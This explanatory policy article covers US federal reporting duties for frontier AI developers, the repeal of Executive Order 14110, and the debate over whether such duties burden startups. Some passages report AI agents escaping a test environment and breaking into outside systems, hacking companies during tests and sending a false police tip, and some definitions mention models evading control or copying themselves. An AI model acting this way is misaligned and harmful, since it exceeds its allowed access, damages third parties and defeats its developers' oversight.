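# Startups and Reporting Duties for Developers of Very Large AI Models in US Federal Policy

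## Background: the federal reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

From October 2023 to January 2025, US federal policy required companies that train the largest AI models to tell the government about them. President Joe Biden created this duty by executive order, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Prominent technology investors had campaigned against it. Opponents argued then, and still argue in disputes over the bills of 2026, that such duties burden startups and so protect the large companies already in the market. Defenders reply that the duty reached only a handful of rich companies and gave officials information they could not get otherwise.

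### Terms

To train an AI model, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or *weights*, until the model does well on its training data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 operations or 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations). Reporters sometimes confuse this total with hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. Fortune (2024), for example, described the order's test for models in calculations per second. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

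A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. In the later laws and bills, a *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training compute exceeds the threshold. People also use the term informally for any of the most capable models available, regardless of training compute.

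Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used a third term, "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to block such uses.

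None of these federal texts defines *startup*. The word ordinarily means a young company, usually funded by venture capital, that hopes to grow fast. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz calls such companies "Little Tech". Federal law has a different category, the small business. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), it set the upper limit for a small business at $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. The two categories only partly overlap. A two-year-old AI company with a billion dollars from investors is a startup to its funders and may have almost no revenue, yet it can buy computing power that no ordinary small business could afford.

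### Five duties under one word

"Reporting" covers at least five duties in this debate, and an argument that works against one may not apply to another. A company may have to notify the government that it is training, or plans to train, a model above the threshold, so officials learn of the model before it exists. It may have to publish information, for instance in a *transparency report*, which accompanies a new model and describes its uses, limits and risk assessments. Anyone can read this information, including rivals. A company may also have to send the government an *incident report* within a fixed time after a serious safety failure. A company without failures has nothing to file, though it still needs people watching for them.

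An *independent audit* requires more of the company, because an outside party checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework. Approval before release is a different kind of requirement, under which the company may not release its model until an official agrees. Notices, publications and incident reports are *reporting obligations* in the strict sense, because they require the company to disclose information but leave it free to release what it likes.

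Biden's order required developers to give the government advance notice and to confidentially disclose information to it, including the results of safety tests. It did not require them to publish anything, report incidents by a deadline, undergo an outside audit or get approval.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Congress he had counted 136 separate requirements in it (The Washington Times, 2024). Most were instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models to provide information on a continuing basis.

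The companies had to report on three subjects. The first was their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it. The second was who owned and held the model's weights and how the company protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The third was the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on whether the model made biological weapons easier to get, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, could use tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

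A definition that turns on dangerous abilities is awkward for a duty that begins before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The order therefore set provisional numbers. Until the Secretary chose others, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. (Why 10^26, and whom it catches, is a subject of its own.)

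Computing clusters had a separate threshold, which applied to their owners, including cloud companies that trained no models. Owners had to report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power if its machines were in a single data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, though no real cluster runs continuously at its maximum speed. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip, the standard AI processor of the time. Based on that figure, a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold.

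Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. A neighbouring provision, on foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train models, rested on a different emergency law. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey is the only reporting on models that Commerce is known to have compelled under the order, which matters for the later argument about burdens.

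### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey was done only once, but the order asked for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and studies defence industries, published a proposed rule that would make the reporting regular.

Companies would have reported to the Bureau by email each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each company would have listed any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above the cluster threshold, that it had under way or planned within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the Bureau found an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to fix it, and 7 days to answer any follow-up question. The questions had to cover the three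 subjects of the order and other information on safety, reliability or national security risks, and the Bureau could add topics of its own. A company that then stopped all such work would still have had to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters.

Some details changed who would have to report. Models were covered on the basis of compute alone, whether or not they were shown to be dangerous. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, so developers could not halve their total by counting the pair as one. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, and specified that the 10^20 figure excluded *sparsity*, a shortcut in which chips skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's figure for the H100 assumes sparsity.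 Without it, the chip runs at about half that speed, so the cluster threshold rose to roughly 100,000 H100s.

The rule had no exemption for startups or small companies. It applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included individuals and, through a broad definition of "company", universities and research centres. The Bureau thought an exemption pointless. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were then above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and the department certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small entities. The Bureau estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together. It also conceded that the rule would cover more companies as the technology advanced, though the Secretary could limit the growth by updating the thresholds. Startups therefore depended on the thresholds for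 protection, which would weaken if training got cheaper and the Secretary did not update them.

The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the information companies handed over unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence.

### Was the Defense Production Act stretched?

Opponents in Congress first attacked the order's legal basis. Days before the first deadlines, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. In March, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024), called the order a clear example of executive overreach.

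Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to get things made, whereas AI models were not in short supply in 2023 and section 4.2 neither bought any nor helped anyone make more. Presidents had mostly used the Act to give the government's purchase orders priority or to lend money to manufacturers so that they could produce more, as an opinion piece in The Hill recounts. Chilson complained that the order let the government watch over a whole industry for risks that had nothing to do with production. At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina added that the powers had "no logical sunset", since AI would not go away as a war does, and cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states told the Commerce Secretary that the reporting regime lacked legal authority. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in *Huddleston Testimony*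 (2024) that authority a president has once claimed is hard to take back, and that the next person to use it may have quite different views.

The reply starts from the text of the Act, which contains several powers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that Biden used Title VII, which covers information gathering, and not Title I, which lets a president compel companies to serve the government first. Title VII lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the Act, and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security had run such studies for many years, and its under secretary, Alan Estevez, relied on that history in the press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute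 Providers* (2024).

Commerce also had to explain how AI models relate to defence. It argued in the Federal Register that arms makers already build AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, and will want the most capable models for the same purposes. It said the government therefore needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what a hostile state or group could do with them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," she answered, but AI, chips, data centres and drones are the technology of defence today. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the order, recounts the exchange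 in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* and objects that she skipped the point about shortages.

Commerce seems to have had the stronger argument on the narrow question. The Act permits studies of industry even when there is no shortage, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. The objection becomes stronger the longer the duty lasts and the more it covers. Quarterly questions with no end date, about matters such as whether a model can copy itself, begin to look less like a survey of what the industry can supply and more like supervision that Congress never voted for. No court seems to have ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

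Later events have largely supported Huddleston's warning. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, a Lawfare article judged that he probably had the much stronger Title I in mind, and that Biden's precedent made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The article also stressed that a demand under the Act is not lawful merely because the Act covers AI.

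### The campaign against the order

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day in office. His stated concern was censorship, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Investors had a different complaint. That same month, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", which, according to Time, referred to the compute thresholds. He announced that his firm would back candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who did not.

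The two complaints came together in July 2024. The Republican platform pledged to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. According to Fortune, Horowitz read the pledge aloud on a podcast with his partner Marc Andreessen, called it a good plan, and mentioned that the two had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Andreessen worried on the podcast that America would restrict itself while China pressed on. Senator J.D. Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump was about to choose as his running mate, came closest to the startup argument. He told a Senate hearing that month that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

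Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group, made the plainest statement about small companies when he told Time that the order created "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators" trying to enter the market. NetChoice counts Google, Meta and Amazon among its members, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. This does not make the argument wrong, but in 2024 the people making it on behalf of startups often also had ties to the large companies that had the computing power to come under section 4.2.

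The rule itself drew similar objections. In October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked Commerce to withdraw it, arguing that it was a burden on AI developers and could stifle innovation and expose proprietary information.

### The repeal and the reasons given

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), an executive order that cancelled 78 earlier presidential actions on subjects from diversity programmes to oil leasing. It lists Order 14110 only by number and title, and gives no reason that concerns AI.

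Trump gave his reasons three days later, when he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (O'Brien and Parvini, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, 2025). The order set a goal of American dominance in AI and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal (Federal Register, 2025). The new order contains no reporting duty. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), said more bluntly that Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" and had imposed government control over the technology. "Control" is a strong word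 for section 4.2, which gave officials no power to delay a model.

None of these three documents mentions startups. The fact sheet refers to companies and the private sector, and the closest reference is the replacement order's praise for the country's "entrepreneurial spirit". Biden's order did mention small firms, promising a competitive market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation". The official record therefore does not support the claim that Washington repealed the duty to spare startups. The candidate listened to investors who spoke for startups and did what they wanted, but he had other reasons for doing it and had made his promise months before that podcast. The investors were probably one influence among several, though the documents do not show how large an influence they were.

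Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final version when the order was revoked. AGORA, which tracks AI laws and policies, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal that was never enacted or finalized. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information but left the power to collect it, which came from the Act itself. A later president could in principle have used that power again for as long as Congress kept the Act in force.

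The repeal may have changed little in the short run. Time noted, while the repeal was still only a pledge, that most of the leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments voluntarily. The difference between a voluntary commitment and a legal duty matters when something goes wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its AI agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, the White House responded that notification was "not optional" and called it a critical national security obligation, although the same administration had cancelled the requirement to share safety test results.

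### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the reporting duty in section 4.2.
- 26 January 2024: The Commerce Department sends its mandatory survey to AI developers.
- July 2024: The Republican platform pledges to repeal the order.
- 11 September 2024: Commerce publishes the proposed rule on quarterly reporting.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs the replacement, Order 14179.
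- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, which may not be legal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025).
- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia sign a voluntary safety accord of 308 words at the White House.

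## The argument that reporting burdens startups

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the case for startups at greater length than anyone else. Its two founders began with a manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), in which they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They argued that American power rests on technology, that startups have always led American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX, and that large companies get the government to write rules that newcomers cannot meet.

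The firm's policy staff applied this to AI. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, told the White House that for small companies, complex legal frameworks and reporting requirements are "a competitive threat". Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, has defended the position in essays and on podcasts, and the firm has turned it into a proposal for federal legislation. Taken together, these texts contain an argument with five premises:

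1. Startups have few lawyers or none.
2. The cost of reporting is largely fixed, so it weighs more on a small company than on a large one.
3. Reporting duties reach startups already, or will do so as training gets cheaper and lawmakers widen the rules.
4. With fewer startups, the country gets less innovation and loses ground to China.
5. The government can deal with the harms of AI by punishing harmful use under existing law.

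The argument depends most on premises 3 and 5. If reporting duties never reach startups, it does not matter how few lawyers they have. If punishing harmful use does not deal with the harms, the other premises show only that reporting is a burden, which Congress would have to weigh against any benefits of the reports.

### Premise 1: startups have few lawyers or none

Ramaswamy and colleagues write that some startups have a small legal team and others have no lawyer at all. Perault's *AI Model Facts* contrasts them with large platforms that may employ thousands of lawyers, along with policy staff who can work with regulators to make the rules easier to follow. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, that spend a good part of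 their investors' money on computing power. He says even one impact report is a major task for these companies and may mean hiring people or paying an outside firm.

However, a startup that spends $100 million on training can afford a lawyer, who at $500,000 a year would cost half of one percent of that sum. Appenzeller responds that startups lack time more than money, because they are in a foot race that the fastest wins. Perault adds that a small team has few people to spare for managing outside advisers, even when it can pay them. According to Appenzeller, some founders have put off expanding to Europe because they find the rules there too complicated.

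This is believable, but Appenzeller is an investor talking about companies he does not name, and he gives no figures for the delay. The delay must also depend on what the duty requires. An outside audit could occupy seven engineers for weeks. A notice that they are training a model above a certain size would probably take them an afternoon to write, though answering the follow-up questions that Commerce planned in 2024 would have taken longer.

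### Premise 2: the cost of reporting is largely fixed

A reporting duty that cost every company $1 million a year would use up 10 percent of revenue at a company that takes in $10 million, and 0.001 percent at one that takes in $100 billion. A startup still training its first model may have no revenue and would have to pay out of its investors' capital. Perault says the fixed part of the cost could be large because governments usually penalise false or incomplete disclosures, sometimes with criminal penalties, so even a small company has to check everything before it files. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he added that a company with more to spend on compliance pulls fewer engineers away from its product. Each additional state with its own rules adds another fixed cost, which is part of a16z's objection to state laws in *The Commerce Clause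 in the Age of AI*.

Only part of the cost is fixed, though. Every company must read the law and set up a procedure, but a company with twenty large training runs has more to list than a company with one, and more failures mean more incident reports. Nobody seems to know how much of the cost is fixed. In *The Evidence Gap*, a16z itself asks lawmakers to build a better record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws, because judges now have too little evidence.

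Perault would resolve the doubt in favour of startups. Lawmakers should impose a disclosure duty, he writes, only if its public benefits "clearly outweigh the cost to Little Tech". The word "clearly" means that the duty would be rejected when the figures are missing. He also cites the Treasury Department, which had recently said that disclosure rules should be tailored to avoid burdening small businesses. The department was discussing a law that made companies report their owners. Supporters of reporting would agree, and say they have already tailored their rules by applying them only to very large models.

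### Premise 3: the duties reach startups, or soon will

Some startups train a very large model from scratch, but many more adapt a model that someone else has trained.

Appenzeller says his firm has had startups that spent $100 million on training in their first year, and that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than that. He thinks anyone who wants to build a competitive large language model will reach that figure, but a company that makes a music model may not. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, Perault said a technical colleague had told him that every model costs $100 million to build. Appenzeller's remark about music models contradicts this.

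A startup can have a handful of employees and still train a model that regulators would call very large. Defenders of reporting reply that this is exactly the kind of company that should report, since a small team's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. They add that there are very few such companies. The Commerce Department counted at most 15 above its thresholds in 2024.

Perault told Labenz that a rule for only five, ten or fifteen companies is "the thing we fear most", because lawmakers who write it have accepted that only a few companies will ever build the most capable models, and the rule then helps make this true. Labenz answered that the cost of computing power already keeps the number of companies small, and that when he asks people to list the top AI developers, they never name more than ten. Perault agreed that such barriers exist and asked why the government should add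 another.

The argument that reporting duties deter founders from competing is coherent, but it differs from the argument that they burden existing startups. If the duties apply to only a few companies, they burden few startups today. There may be founders who would otherwise have tried to compete, but it is hard to count them or to show that a reporting duty, rather than the price of chips, deterred them.

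The firm also worries that a fixed threshold will apply to more developers as chips get faster. Appenzeller calls any compute threshold written into law "a time bomb" for this reason. He says that AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years and that one of Nvidia's H100 chips now performs about four quadrillion operations per second. On his figures, a single H100 would need almost 800 years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, and a chip a thousand times faster would need about nine and a half months. He is right that a fixed threshold would eventually apply to hobbyists, but only if chips keep improving at the same pace for another decade and nobody updates the law. Startups with large clusters would reach the threshold much sooner. Perault doubts that lawmakers can keep up.

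Appenzeller and Perault would both rather exempt companies by revenue, since a company with large sales can pay for compliance, but they have reservations about this too. Appenzeller mentions a company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months, with only tens of employees. That revenue would put it in the same category as Google under California's disclosure law, SB 53. Perault concedes that a lawmaker could fairly reply that one of those employees should be a general counsel.

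Some startups build on another developer's model, for example by training an open-weight model further on legal texts to make it more useful to lawyers. Appenzeller asks whether the law should count only the startup's own computing operations, only the original developer's, or both. If the law counts both, the startup may cross the threshold without knowing it, because the original developer may never have published its figure.

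Lawmakers can fix this when they draft the rule, and the two sides are close to agreement on this point. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce asked companies to list their training runs above the threshold, so a startup that only adapted a model with a small run of its own would apparently have had nothing to list. Perault similarly would put disclosure duties on the developer of the original model. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would give the lightest requirements to companies that only use other people's AI tools.

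Startups that adapt models could still suffer indirectly if developers stopped publishing weights. Appenzeller says that some open models now have licences that exclude the European Union, and that American companies have slowed their open releases partly for fear of lawsuits. But the risk of lawsuits comes from liability law, and a developer that has filed a report can still publish its weights.

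### Premise 4: fewer startups mean less innovation and a weaker position against China

Ramaswamy and colleagues count more than 5,000 American AI startups that received funding between 2013 and 2023, and they credit startups with all the recent cutting-edge products in AI. Appenzeller says that nearly all of the most valuable American companies, except Microsoft, were startups or did not exist twenty years ago. This is slightly overstated, since Amazon and Google were already publicly traded by 2005, though they had been startups not long before. Perault adds that monopolies tend to innovate slowly, and he compares an AI market of a few closely supervised companies to the old telephone monopoly.

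Even if all of this is true, reporting requirements might not reduce the number of startups. So few companies were above Commerce's thresholds in 2024 that nearly all of those 5,000 startups would have had nothing to report. Perault thinks even a temporary burden would slow the few that want to train very large models. When Labenz suggested strict rules that would expire after a few years, Perault compared them to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile. Perault assumes the burden would be that heavy, but its size is in dispute. A quarterly report might be a much lighter burden than the comparison suggests, and a full audit might be a heavier one.

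The evidence about China does little to show that reporting makes American developers less competitive. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a warning that other countries may catch up if Washington neglects competitiveness. But when R1 came out in January 2025, American developers had faced little federal reporting beyond the Commerce Department's one survey, so reporting cannot explain how DeepSeek gained on them.

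Appenzeller argues more convincingly that anyone can download capable Chinese models, so slowing down American developers does little for safety. "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules," he says. This is a strong argument against banning the release of certain models, but a weaker one against a reporting duty, because officials still learn what American companies have built, even if they learn nothing about DeepSeek.

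### Premise 5: existing law can punish harmful use

The firm's general principle is that governments should regulate the use of AI, not its development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but no special law governs how hammers are made. Similarly, he writes, lawmakers put no burdens on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data on the internet, and held people responsible for what they did with it. On this view, fraud law still applies when someone uses AI to commit fraud.

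On this view, rules on development address such harms only indirectly. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* likens them to a bank shot in billiards, because to prevent fraud the government asks everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it, when it could simply prosecute fraudsters. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues also argue that such rules are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. They say lawmakers should wait until they better understand what risks AI adds to existing ones.

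Perault complains that people hear the first half of the principle and ignore the second. He wants more prosecutors, with the technical training to recognise when someone has used AI to break the law, and he accepts new laws where existing ones have gaps. He also learned during a summer at the Justice Department that lawyers spend most of their time building cases, because violations are rarely obvious.

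The hammer is a convenient example, because American law regulates how companies make other products, such as medicines and aircraft, well before anyone gets hurt. A duty to report is milder than most of those rules. Still, Perault's approach seems sensible for fraud, discrimination or intimate images made without consent, where one person harms another, the victim usually finds out eventually, and the law already recognizes the harm.

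It fits less well when the harm starts inside a laboratory before the company has released anything. Labenz raised this with Perault, comparing AI developers to biologists who make viruses more dangerous to study them. Perault replied that society gives researchers wide latitude because the same research may produce cures, and that the law should punish whoever releases a virus. Labenz answered that a fine is not much use after a pandemic has killed ten million people. Perault said more than once that he did not know how the law treats biological research. The law is less favourable to his argument than he assumed, because American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and report any release.

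Something like Labenz's example happened on a smaller scale in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

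In these cases the developers were the only users, so no customer had misused a product. Under existing law, the victims could sue and the prosecutors Perault has in mind could investigate, but only after they learned what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the public would have depended on OpenAI to detect the break-in and admit responsibility.

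The same events partly support Perault, who told Labenz that a published safety document does not prevent safety incidents. Anthropic publishes a well-known one, which Perault cites as good voluntary disclosure, and its models broke into three companies anyway. Labenz had already granted that safety plans and incident reports are a weak barrier, and said their purpose is to avoid "flying blind". Section 4.2 of Biden's order would have required OpenAI to tell Commerce how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Officials would then have known what the prototype could do, though probably not that the test was about to go wrong.

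Appenzeller also doubted that there was much to report. He said that models could work alone for a few minutes or hours at most, and only on very simple tasks, and that they could tell people little they couldn't find with a Google search. The break-ins have made his claim about how well models work alone hard to maintain.

Companies may also suffer when officials know little. The research institute LawAI criticises a 2026 federal decision against one AI company, in which the government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a policy manager at the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI similarly complains that developers have no clear legal obligations and federal agencies have no formal direction. A startup with seven employees would presumably find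 an improvised intervention harder to handle than a reporting requirement.

The venture capital firm a16z accepts that the government needs to know more about AI. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test whether AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. The office could test any model on the market without permission. To test an unreleased prototype, it would first have to know that the prototype exists, either because the law requires the company to report it or because the company volunteers the information. The firm does not propose such a requirement.

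### The constitutional version: disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from censorship and from laws that force them to speak, and courts extend this protection to companies. Perault argues that many proposed AI disclosure requirements would violate it. He relies on two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made online businesses assess the risk that children would see harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report twice a year on how they moderate content, because the reports would have made them state views on contested subjects. Perault argues that an AI company that must predict the dangers of its own model is in the same position. He adds that the court in *NetChoice* applied the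 protection against forced speech even to reports that only the government would read, which would matter for a duty to report confidentially, like the one in Biden's order.

A great deal depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- *Strict scrutiny*, the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and has tailored the law narrowly to it. Few laws survive.
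- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, also for commercial speech, and the most lenient. The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

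Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgments. Much of what section 4.2 covered is factual and so looks fairly safe, such as whether a company is training a large model, who owns the weights and how the model scored on a test. A forecast of the chance of catastrophe is a judgment, which a court could more easily object to. The Ninth Circuit drew a roughly similar line in a case about climate reports. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

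The first important AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports his reasoning that the summaries help customers choose between models and are therefore probably commercial speech. However, he applied the *Central Hudson* test and thought it too early to decide whether the law requires more than necessary. He also warned that xAI might still win. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November 2026.

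Even a clear victory for California would not settle whether requiring safety reports is constitutional. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers reading the summaries, and no customer reads a confidential report to the Commerce Department. A court might treat such a report as ordinary regulatory paperwork, or it might decide that the report is not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. Confidentiality does reduce the risk that rivals will learn trade secrets. LawAI notes that some laws direct disclosures to regulators rather than the public, and that California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

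The firm's own guests are more cautious than Perault. In a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina calls this "very much a developing area of the law" and says that some of the challenged disclosure laws have survived. The constitutional argument also has little to do with startups, because it applies to Google as much as to a seven-person company, except on the question of whether a duty is unduly burdensome.

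### What the firm would let the government require

The firm does not oppose all mandatory disclosure. In April 2025, as Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025) reported, it offered a proposal of its own. Perault called it "AI Model Facts", a short fact sheet for each new model, similar to the nutrition label on food. The later roadmap for Congress contains a revised version, under which developers of base models would have to state:

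- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- what it is for, and what kinds of input and output it supports;
- which languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

The firm would exempt less powerful models and would not require anyone to reveal trade secrets or model weights. The original proposal also included the location of the company's headquarters and, more tentatively, the model's scores on standard tests, but neither is on the later list.

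The firm supports some legally required transparency, but its list has almost nothing in common with the reporting duty that Trump repealed. Developers would have to tell customers what they are buying once a model is on sale, but would not have to tell officials about training in progress, the security of the weights, dangerous abilities or accidents. The exemption for less powerful models also requires someone to decide which models are powerful. The firm has argued at length that compute and cost are bad measures for this kind of decision, but it does not propose another in the roadmap.

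### Others who make the argument

Microsoft's leaders endorsed a milder version of this argument in 2024. *AI for startups*, a statement that Nadella, Smith and colleagues signed with Andreessen and Horowitz, calls for regulation that focuses on misuse and whose benefits exceed its costs, and for lawmakers to count unnecessary bureaucratic burdens on startups among those costs. It does not single out reporting.

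The investor David Sacks objects mainly to how many companies the rules would cover. In October 2026 he attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic, but wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Perault could not easily agree, because he fears a rule that covers only a few companies.

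*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece from the newsletter amuse on X, accepts that the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. But it raises a concern about the outside assessors those companies would have to hire. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, a new laboratory could run out of money while it waits.

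## Which developers a compute threshold reaches

Whether reporting duties reach startups depends on where lawmakers set the compute threshold, what a training run costs, and whether coverage also depends on a company's revenue or spending. In October 2026, a draft bill from Anthropic with a threshold at a tenth of the figure in Biden's order started a public dispute over whether such duties would reach startups.

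### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers could define a "very large" model by its number of parameters, by its abilities or by its price. Most have chosen training compute, chiefly because a developer can calculate it in advance. For an ordinary language model the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

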